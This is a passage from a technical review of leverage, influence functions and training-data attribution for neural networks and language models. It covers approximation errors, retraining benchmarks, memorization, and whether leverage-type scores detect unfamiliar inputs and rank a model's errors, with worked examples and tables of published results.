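The smallest case has one training example and two parameters in different layers, with tangent features (1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the exact matrix is [1.01, 1; 1, 1.01] and the leverage is 2/2.01, or 0.995. Setting the cross-layer entries to zero gives [1.01, 0; 0, 1.01], and the leverage becomes 2/1.01, or 1.98. In general, if each layer's block is exact but the cross-layer entries are set to zero, a leverage can approach the number of layers. The other stages of EKFAC can add errors of their own.

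A leverage above 1 makes 1 − h_i negative, which reverses the sign of the leave-one-out residual. A leverage close to 1 makes that residual very large. Nodet and George therefore clip leverages to the range from 0 to 0.9999. The lower limit is only a precaution, since the leverage is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers and can't be negative.

Clipping keeps the formula usable but does not recover the correct value. HeC3 multiplies the squared residual of an example clipped at 0.9999 by 100 million, so a few clipped examples could dominate the estimate for every test case that depends on them. The even-noise estimator doesn't divide by 1 − h_i, so it needs no clipping.

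Approximating leverages does less harm in some uses than in others. For example, the average coverage of Fadnavis's conformal intervals does not depend on exact leverages, as long as the approximation uses only the training part of the data.

### What the damping constant does

The constant λ makes F invertible and also determines which inputs look unusual. As with ridge leverage, inputs in directions that no training example covers stand out sharply when λ is small but not when it is large.

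Like the sum of squared weights in ridge regression, the variance estimator Ho misses inputs that lie along directions the training data never reach. It multiplies the squared component along direction j by s_j/(s_j + λ)², which is largest when s_j equals λ and zero when the training data never reach direction j.

Nodet and George found that a λ close to the weight decay used in training worked well on two small image datasets. This is the natural choice, since λ stands for the training penalty in the derivation. However, their objective sums the errors over examples, so if the training software averages them, as it often does, the matching λ grows in proportion to the number of examples.

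Damped leverage also depends on which parameters a network uses to represent its function. For example, a network without nonlinear functions that predicts w_1 w_2 x gives the same output, x, with w_1 = w_2 = 1 as with w_1 = 10 and w_2 = 0.1. Its tangent features are (w_2 x, w_1 x), so for the inputs of the five-point example and λ = 100, the leverage at input 10 is 0.56 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. As λ approaches 0, both values approach 0.77. Weight decay reduces this ambiguity because it favors the pair with equal parameters.

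The approximation has limits that no choice of λ removes. It assumes that training on a slightly different sample would leave the network close to its present parameters. Nodet and George cite evidence that tangent features change mostly in a short early phase of training and then settle, which supports the assumption for continued training. But training again from a different random start may produce very different parameters. Tangent features can also miss parts of the function. In the threshold network, the output's derivative with respect to c is zero at every training input, so tangent features give the same leverages as the last layer and miss the jump.

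Nodet and George also avoid the p(1 − p) problem in their classification experiments by training the networks with squared error, using a target of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the others. Most classifiers, including language models, output probabilities and are trained with a different loss. Nodet and George plan to use Pregibon's work to extend the method to these classifiers, and they list the accuracy of the linear approximation and of the approximate inverse as questions for further study.

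### What counts as an example in a language model?

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Every token in the training text is thus an outcome, and a single document can contain thousands. In recent work on data attribution, which estimates how training data affect a model's behavior, researchers have had to choose a unit, such as the token or the document. They mostly measure influence rather than leverage, but defining leverage requires the same choice.

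The token is the closest match to the original definition, because it is the outcome one could change while keeping everything else fixed. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores whole training samples or single tokens, and uses the token scores to show which part of a sample matters. In instruction fine-tuning, the unit is usually a prompt with its answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the standard gradient for this unit, which is taken from the average loss over the answer's tokens.

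Averaging gradients over a document's tokens can hide what the document contributes. Opposite gradients cancel, and one unusual token among a thousand ordinary ones has little effect on the mean. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) improves attribution by scoring tokens separately and combining only the highest scores.

Adding up the token scores doesn't solve the problem either. In least squares, the errors after deleting a group of examples are (I − H_G)^-1 e_G, where e_G holds the group's residuals and H_G holds the weights of the group's outcomes in the group's predictions. In the earlier case of two identical examples at input 10, each with a leverage of 0.48, deleting one would make its error 1.92 times its residual, and deleting both would make each error 24 times the residual. Likewise, the tokens in a repetitive document, or in a set of near-copies, could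 have low leverage individually and high leverage as a group.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should score the same units of data, such as documents or tokens, that the planned intervention will act on. They describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a small language model. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalizing selected tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. In a licensing dispute, the relevant unit would be the source, such as a publisher, but *Prototype Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether its token scores combine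 coherently into scores for longer texts.

The other choice is which training stages to include in F. The table gives the training data of the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, as listed in *OLMoTrace* (2025).

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Post-training supplies about 0.035 percent of the tokens. If F covers all stages equally, pretraining dominates it and almost any ordinary text will have low leverage. If F covers only post-training, a question may have high leverage even when its subject appears in millions of pretraining documents.

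*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) argues for including pretraining because models acquire most of their knowledge there. That is a good reason when the concern is factual error. But a model learns to refuse dangerous requests mainly in post-training, so low leverage based on pretraining text would be falsely reassuring about that behavior. An analyst could compute leverage separately for each stage and compare the results.

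Outcomes are also harder to define in post-training. Some methods train on preferences between pairs of answers, and others use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for text it writes. That text changes whenever the model does, so it is no longer possible to change one outcome while keeping the inputs fixed.

Even within pretraining, the effect of a document depends on when the model reads it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that literary texts move a model towards its final parameters mostly early in training, and scientific and technical texts mostly later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks the influence of different kinds of tokens, such as word endings and repeated patterns, over the training of a small model. An F computed at the final parameters represents every document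 by its tangent features at the end of training, even if the document had its main effect when the network was very different.

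## Influence functions and retraining

Leverage measures how far a prediction would move if a training outcome changed. Another way to measure dependence on an example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Repeating this for every example takes far too long with a large network, so researchers usually use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example. The classic estimate in data attribution is the influence function.

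### The exact effect of a removal and its first-order estimate

In least squares, the deletion formula gives the exact effect. Removing example i changes the prediction at x_0 by

−h_0i e_i / (1 − h_i)

where h_0i is the weight that the prediction puts on example i.

The influence function starts from a smaller change. Suppose the analyst multiplies example i's squared residual by 1 − ε before fitting. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary fit, and at ε = 1 the example no longer counts. The algebra behind the deletion formula then gives a change of

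−ε h_0i e_i / (1 − ε h_i)

The influence function is the slope of this curve at ε = 0, which is −h_0i e_i. Using it to estimate the effect of removing an example entirely assumes that the slope stays constant up to ε = 1. The estimate is therefore 1 − h_i times the true change, so it is worst for the examples with the most leverage.

The table shows both quantities for the five-point line's prediction at input 20, which is 14.88.

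| Example removed | Input | Leverage | Influence function | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 2.12 |

Halving the fifth example's weight raises the prediction by 0.16, and cutting the weight to a tenth raises it by 0.89. More than half of the full change of 2.12 comes from removing the last tenth of the weight, which the slope at ε = 0 does not predict. Because of this error, the influence function ranks the second example as the most influential, although removing the fifth changes the prediction more than five times as much.

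### Examples that back each other up

The exact effect of removing one example can also mislead, because it can miss how much the fit depends on several examples together. In the earlier version of the five-point data with two copies of the example at input 10, each copy has a leverage of 0.48 instead of 0.92. Removing either copy moves the prediction at input 20 by only 0.09, because the other copy keeps the line close to where it was. Removing both moves it by 2.21.

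*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. A result appears only if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group, or groups 1 and 3 together, changes nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 together removes the result. No sum of separate scores for the groups can reproduce this pattern.

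### Small sets that reverse a conclusion

An analyst may want to find the small set of examples whose removal changes a result the most. Trying every set is impractical, since a dataset of 57,477 examples already contains about 1.65 billion pairs. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence functions instead. To first order, the effect of removing a set is the sum of its examples' separate influences, so the set of a given size with the largest predicted effect consists of the examples with the largest influences in the chosen direction. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) describes the resulting measure of robustness, in which the analyst ranks the examples by influence and adds them to the set until the predicted change would reverse the conclusion. The approximation is best for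 small sets, since it describes changes close to the original data.

Refitting the model without the chosen set then gives the exact change, which is a lower bound on the largest change that removing any set of that size could cause. Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1 percent of the sample could reverse some results of high-profile economics studies, even where the standard errors were small. They consider this important because surveys always miss some people and economists hope their conclusions hold beyond the people they studied.

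The search can miss a fragile result when the result depends on a group of similar, high-leverage examples. For example, we can search the data with two copies at input 10 for the pair of examples whose removal would raise the prediction at input 20 the most. The example at input 3 has an influence of 0.14 and each copy has an influence of 0.05, so the search picks the example at input 3 and one copy. Removing that pair raises the prediction by 0.19, but removing both copies raises it by 2.21.

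Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to AI evaluations. On platforms such as Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The platform turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which the probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. The table shows how many votes the researchers removed to change the top-ranked model. They confirmed each change by refitting the ranking without those votes, but they note that their search may miss smaller sets.

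| Platform | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

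In the Chatbot Arena data, the two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The version that lost had played more matches than any other model, so a single vote should have had little leverage over its score. The votes changed the ranking because their unexpected outcomes gave them large residuals and because the top two scores were almost equal. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's greater stability partly to its carefully designed questions and expert judges.

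These checks can show that a ranking depends on a few votes. But they use only the data already collected, so a ranking that passes may still change with different users or questions.

### Influence functions for neural networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. For any model trained by minimizing a smooth loss, the estimated change in the loss on a test case after removing example i is

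g_0' H^-1 g_i

where g_0 and g_i are the gradients of the loss on the test case and on example i with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For least squares, with half the squared error as the loss, this equals the test case's residual times h_0i e_i. The loss version thus requires the test case's outcome. An analyst who lacks it can still estimate the change in the prediction.

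The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, point out that the deep network on which Koh and Liang succeeded had only 2,600 parameters. They tested how well the estimates matched retraining as networks grew, starting with the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

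These figures come from the single test point with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training examples. Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates varied considerably between test points. On ImageNet, the retraining results were also noisy, so some of the disagreement there may come from retraining rather than from errors in the influence function.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

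1. Retraining usually starts from fresh random parameters, while an influence function describes a change near the current ones.
2. The damping constant that makes the Hessian invertible also keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
3. Training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The influence function treats the change as linear.
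5. Large networks require an approximate solution in place of the exact inverse.

In the five-point example, the fourth source causes the entire error. In the networks that Bae and colleagues studied, the first three sources caused most of the error, and the errors from the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. Damping may be part of the reason, because it lowers every example's leverage, as a ridge penalty does.

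*If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) concluded that influence functions approximate reasonably well how a trained network would change if it were adjusted to remove one example's effect while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values. This is called the proximal Bregman response function. It can help identify mislabeled examples, but a model that had never seen the example might behave quite differently. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopted this interpretation and extended the method to large language models, using EKFAC to approximate the inverse Hessian.

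Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer another justification for influence functions. They study how the distribution of a model's outputs over random training runs depends on the data, and derive influence functions as a limiting case without assuming a single minimum. The threshold network described earlier predicts 3 or 8 at input 7, depending on its starting point, and removing a training example could change how often each prediction occurs. In other cases, an example can change the distribution without changing its average.

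### Agreement with retraining

Recent work mostly measures the accuracy of attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data. They add up the attribution scores of the removed examples to predict how the output for a test input will change. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over test inputs. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the correct order for every test input.

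Randomness in training lowers this score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the ordinary correlation shrinks according to

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset, and λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, the median λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For a language model on WikiText, λ was 0.39. Low scores in older studies may therefore be partly due to noisy retraining. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it.

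In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the examples, then asking how that training run would have gone with different data. MAGIC applies the chain rule backward through every training step to compute the exact derivative of a test output with respect to each example's weight. It does not need an approximate Hessian or a converged training run, but training must be smooth enough for small changes in the example weights to have predictable effects.

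The drawback is that each test input takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by running the backward calculation on combinations of test inputs. The table includes the paper's method, SPELL, with 50 backward calculations for 500 test inputs. It also includes a comparison from *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) of MAGIC with three methods that need less computation. SOURCE approximates the backward calculation by dividing training into a few segments, while EKFAC and TrackStar are influence functions computed from the final model.

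| Study | Model and training data | Test inputs | MAGIC | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instruction data | MMLU exam questions | 0.97 | About chance |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, WikiText | WikiText test passages | 0.98 | SOURCE 0.39, EKFAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.91 | SPELL 0.34 |
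| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model, TinyStories | Held-out stories | 0.995 | SPELL 0.39 |

The figures from the first and third studies come from removing 1 percent of the training data. All three language models were already pretrained, and the scores cover only the data used to fine-tune them. Fixing the randomness also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they are designed to estimate an average over training runs. The gap is still large, and it shows that approximations in the older methods lose most of the information about which data matter.

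MAGIC calculates the slope exactly, but its predictions still rely on the slope staying constant. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Chen and colleagues, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5 percent of the data instead of 1 percent. Random removals are also an easy test because they rarely remove both copies of an important example that appears twice in the training data. A random 1 percent subset includes both only about once in 10,000 draws, so a method could score close to 1 and still miss every such pair.

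These test inputs came from the same dataset as the training data, except for those given to Gemma-2B, which Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on general instructions and tested on exam questions. The score of 0.97 there shows that attribution can remain accurate on inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data. But the score measures how well the method predicts changes in the loss between retrained models, not whether the loss is high.

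Quirke and colleagues also took a language model whose original training data had been filtered to exclude hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuned it partly on text related to biosecurity. They then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped the model answer multiple-choice questions on the subject. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on these questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. This is good evidence that the scores identified text the model relied on, although the same questions were used to calculate the scores.

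### Removing every example with a given property

An influence function can accurately predict the effect of retraining without explaining what the influential examples have in common with the test input. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by removing all training sentences with a chosen property and training a second model on the rest. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", and facts that link two entities, such as a country and its capital. They kept the test cases that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. The full model presumably learned the answers to these cases from the removed sentences, so an influence function should rank those sentences highly.

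The models were similar to GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The share of the ten most influential sentences that had the relevant property reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was only 30 percent for reflexives and at most 35 percent for facts. A simple search for matching words found the right sentences for reflexives every time.

Many of the other sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one entity may matter, because a model can guess some capitals from how often it has seen a city's name. Removing the sentences that linked the entities lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points.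 The top-ranked examples are therefore a poor guide to whether the training data cover a subject.

### Memorization and membership inference

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used retraining in 2020 to study what networks memorize. Their memorization score is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly when the example is in its training set, minus the probability when it is not. They estimated both probabilities by training many networks on random subsets of the data. A high score means networks usually misclassify the example unless they were trained on it.

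The least-squares counterpart is the change in an example's own fitted value when that example is added to the training set. This change equals h_i e_(i), the leverage times the leave-one-out residual. For the fifth example it is −0.92, but it would be zero if the outcome were 9, as the other examples predict. High leverage makes memorization possible, but the model memorizes an outcome only if the other examples fail to predict it.

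According to Dorseuil and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang argue that good generalization requires memorization when the data have a long tail of rare cases. If a training set contains only one photograph of an unusual kind of truck, the network can learn that kind only from that photograph. Memorizing the photograph helps when the test data contain similar trucks, so the argument concerns rare cases within one distribution.

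Memorization also exposes examples to membership inference, the privacy attack described earlier. The strongest attacks compare an example's loss under models trained with it and without it. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, Dorseuil and colleagues show that the expected difference between the two squared errors is, for an example with low leverage, roughly

2 × leverage × (noise in the example's outcome)²

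An example is most exposed if it has both an unusual input and an unexpected outcome. Two methods estimate the difference in loss from one trained model. The influence function gives 2h_i e_i², and a Newton step, which uses the Hessian without the example, gives 2h_i e_i²/(1 − h_i). For the fifth example, the true difference is 0.99, but the influence function gives 0.01 and the Newton step gives 0.15. Both estimates are too small because they treat the loss as linear.

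In the earlier results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last-layer version of these scores identified exposed examples better than the training loss did. Results on other datasets were mixed. The table shows the percentage of the most exposed 1 percent of examples that ranked in the top 5 percent by each score. A random ranking would put 5 percent of them there.

| Data and model | Training loss | Influence function | Newton step |
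|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, neural network | 52 | 76 | 75 |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Blood-cell images, only the last layer trained | 74 | 87 | 90 |
| Film-review sentences, BERT fully fine-tuned | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Film-review sentences, only BERT's last layer trained | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The score's advantage over the loss was largest for the house-price network. The score did poorly with ridge regression on the same data, even though the theory suits that model best. With thousands of examples and only a few coefficients, no example has much effect on the fit, so exposure probably varies little. The Newton step's correction for leverage hardly mattered in any of these settings.

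The study by Dorseuil and colleagues supports combining leverage and residual to measure memorization. It ranked only training examples, so it does not test whether leverage predicts errors on new inputs, shifted or not.

### Removal effects at a shifted input

Removal effects can measure the uncertainty of a prediction for a deployment case whose outcome is unknown. The squares of the exact changes in the prediction at input 20 sum to 4.66, the value of Nodet and George's variance estimate HeC3 in the previous section. The same sum calculated with influence functions is only 0.12, because they leave out most of the fifth example's effect. Influence functions may therefore underestimate uncertainty after a shift most where the prediction depends on a few high-leverage examples.

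The brittleness test gives a similar measure for classifiers. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the most influential training examples researchers must remove to change the predicted class of a test input. A prediction that changes after a few removals may still be correct, but it rests on little evidence, like a regression prediction with high leverage.

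A stable prediction can also be wrong. In the earlier case where the true relation flattens at 8, the five lines fitted with one example removed predict between 14.5 and 17.0 at input 20. A perfect attribution method would predict all five values exactly without showing that they are all far too high. Like PRESS, removal effects don't detect a change in the labeling rule.

Attribution is more useful once some results from the new setting are available. *GUILD* (2026) is a method for collecting demonstrations for imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded behavior. It uses MAGIC to calculate how changing each demonstration's weight would affect a performance measure in the target domain, where the model will be used. This can show which kinds of demonstrations help there, but it requires first measuring the model's performance in that domain.

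## Whether leverage-type scores predict a network's failures on shifted data

An analyst can compute leverage in last-layer or tangent features from the new inputs, the trained network and the old data, before any outcomes arrive from the new setting. The same is true of closely related scores, which most researchers call feature distances. Researchers have tested such scores on three tasks, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

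### Detection, error ranking and error-rate forecasting

In detection, a score has to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the model gets them right. In error ranking, it has to place the inputs the model gets wrong above those it gets right. In error-rate forecasting, the analyst needs an error rate for a whole dataset, such as 23 percent.

Suppose a model gets 5 of 50 familiar inputs wrong and 20 of 50 unfamiliar ones wrong. A score of 1 for every unfamiliar input and 0 for every familiar one detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The same score has an AUROC of only 0.70 for predicting errors, because the model gets 30 of the unfamiliar inputs right and 5 of the familiar ones wrong. If the model made 5 errors in each group, the score would still detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly but would predict errors no better than chance.

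Neither AUROC gives the error rates of 10 and 40 percent. Multiplying every score by ten would leave both AUROCs unchanged. To predict error rates from the scores, the analyst needs data that link score values to error rates, and that link has to hold after the shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most common leverage-type score in this work is the Mahalanobis distance in last-layer features. Leverage depends on an input's distance to the mean of all the training data. Detectors for classifiers usually use the distance to the nearest class mean instead, with one covariance matrix for all classes, as *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes. The difference matters because a trained classifier tends to gather each class into its own cluster, so the overall mean can lie in an empty region between clusters. An unfamiliar input there would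 have low leverage, like input 7 in the gap of the five-point data.

*MahaVar* (2026) includes results for a recent version of this distance on three networks trained on ImageNet. The average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images was 0.957 when the unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but 0.715 when they came from SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the detector also accepted 22 percent of the iNaturalist images and 78 percent of the SSB-Hard images.

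In this kind of benchmark, the unfamiliar images belong to none of the network's classes, so the network gets every one of them wrong. After a covariate shift, the classes stay the same, and the network may classify many unfamiliar images correctly. A high AUROC on such a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the score will rank the network's errors above its correct predictions on shifted data.

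Nodet and George ran a test closer to covariate shift. They randomly grouped the original classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) into two larger classes per dataset, such as tops and bottoms. They then removed one original class, such as bags, from the training data and gave another, such as trousers, random labels. They used two variance estimates, Ho, which assumes the same noise variance everywhere, and HeC3, which also uses the leave-one-out residuals. The table shows the average AUROC over five runs and the spread between runs.

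| Test images to identify | Dataset | Ho | HeC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the removed class | MNIST | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |
| From the removed class | Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.68 ± 0.22 |
| From the class with random labels | MNIST | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| From the class with random labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.80 ± 0.15 |
| Corrected by adding the removed class | MNIST | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
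| Corrected by adding the removed class | Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.16 |

Both estimates detect the removed class better than chance on average, but results on Fashion-MNIST vary so much between runs that some were probably near chance. Neither estimate is ridge leverage. The sum of squared weights in Ho is low along directions absent from the training data, and images from a removed class may lie partly along those directions. Ridge leverage keeps them, so it might detect the removed class better, but the published tables don't include it.

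The last two rows are the closest to measuring failure under a shift. Nodet and George continued training with the missing class included and recorded which test images changed from wrong to right. A lack of data had caused these errors, so leverage should identify them. The AUROCs are about the same as for detection.

The random grouping probably explains some of the spread between runs. A network that has never seen a bag will assign it to the group whose members it most resembles. If that happens to be the right group, the network classifies bags correctly however unfamiliar they are, and adding them to the training data corrects very little.

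Comparing the two estimates also shows what kind of data would help. For the class with random labels, the ratio of HeC3 to Ho had an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST. A high ratio means the model makes errors on nearby training examples, so cleaning their labels would help more than collecting more images. Leverage alone can't show which would help more, because it doesn't use the labels.

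### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

In a model without an intercept, leverage grows with the squared length of the feature vector, so an input whose features are all half as large as those of a training example has a quarter of that example's leverage. With an intercept, the same holds for distances from the mean. An unfamiliar input that activates a network only weakly can therefore score as more typical than the training data.

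Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* using orthonormal certificates. The method learns 32 perpendicular directions in the last-layer features along which the training examples have values as close to zero as possible. A new input's score is the length of its component in those directions. Leverage is similar in that it gives most weight to directions with little training spread, because it divides each squared component by the spread along that direction, but it uses all directions instead of only 32.

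The researchers trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other five as unfamiliar inputs. They also tested photographs of house numbers, which differ much more from the training images. For comparison, they trained 32 linear classifiers on the same features, with a penalty that kept their weights different, and measured how much the classifiers disagreed.

| Network | Accuracy | Certificates, other classes | Certificates, house numbers | Disagreement, other classes | Disagreement, house numbers |
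|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 82.1% | 0.454 | 0.223 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Wide ResNet | 93.5% | 0.523 | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.869 |

An AUROC of 0.223 means that in 78 percent of pairs, the house number scored as more familiar than the example from the training class. Reversing the score would fix this case but ruin the score on the larger network, and an analyst would need examples of the unfamiliar inputs to know whether to reverse it.

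Gillis and colleagues replaced the length of the component with a score based only on its direction, which doesn't change when the component is scaled. On every network tested, this raised the AUROC for the other five classes by 0.16 to 0.18, and it removed the reversal for house numbers. For the small network, the AUROC rose from 0.454 to a little over 0.6, so even the corrected score detects similar classes only weakly. The experiment doesn't test leverage, but leverage also depends on length.

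Reversals also occur with other scores. In the EEG study, the Mahalanobis distance beat the other classifier-based scores on three kinds of altered brain recordings, including recordings with shuffled channels. It did consistently worse than chance on recordings passed through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. Removing part of the signal might also weaken the features and bring them closer to the mean, but the study's results alone do not establish that.

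*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A common detector of unfamiliar images checks how well the model restores a noisy version of the input. The expected gap in restoration error between unfamiliar and familiar images is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the unfamiliar images are to restore than the familiar ones when each set has a model made for it. If the unfamiliar images are simple enough, the second term is negative and outweighs the first, so the detector ranks them as familiar.

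Features from earlier layers may help, because the last layer discards much of the input. *TrustMix* (2026) found that in deeper networks, Mahalanobis distances from intermediate layers identified unfamiliar inputs better than distances from the last layer alone.

### Ranking the inputs a model gets wrong

Nodet and George also tested whether their estimates rank misclassified images above correctly classified ones. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared the estimates with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

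| Score | AUROC, ResNet | AUROC, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-model ensemble | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ho, last layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| HeC3, last layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On the ResNet, the all-layer estimates nearly match the much slower ensemble. With the last layer alone, Ho falls to 0.67 but HeC3 only to 0.82. Both use the same features and the same inverse matrix, so the difference comes from the leave-one-out residuals in HeC3. With these features, identifying errors therefore depends largely on how badly the network did on similar training images, which can't be computed from the inputs alone.

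This experiment involves no shift, since the test images come from the same collection as the training images. It also leaves out the competing score that takes the least computation, the network's own confidence, which is usually measured as its highest class probability.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared confidence with a distance score for a ResNet that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Confidence predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.923, while distance to the average features of the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. This distance was cruder than a Mahalanobis distance because it ignored correlations between features. Combining it with two measures of confidence in a logistic regression gave 0.881, worse than confidence alone. The regression learned its weights from 1,000 images that included only 76 errors, and it maximized the likelihood of the error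 labels rather than the quality of the ranking, which AUROC measures.

The difference also matters for deciding which predictions to accept. Gogulapati used 1,000 labeled images to set thresholds that guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 5 percent among accepted predictions. A threshold on the spread of the class probabilities accepted 84.8 percent of the test images, and one on the combined score accepted 80.6 percent. With only 250 labeled images, no threshold on either the distance or the combined score could meet the guarantee. The study used one network and one random seed, and it included no shifted data, despite its title.

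Confidence has an advantage over leverage here because many errors occur in regions with plenty of training data. A blurred image of a cat may lie among thousands of training images of cats and dogs, close to the boundary between the two classes. It has low leverage because it resembles many training images, but the network's low confidence still signals a possible error.

Confidence's advantage over distance scores can be much larger in other fields. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) studied models that identify molecules from their mass spectra. It measured how well each score selects reliable predictions, with lower values being better. Confidence had a value of 0.30, and the best distance score had 0.886. The distances included a Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the nearest training examples.

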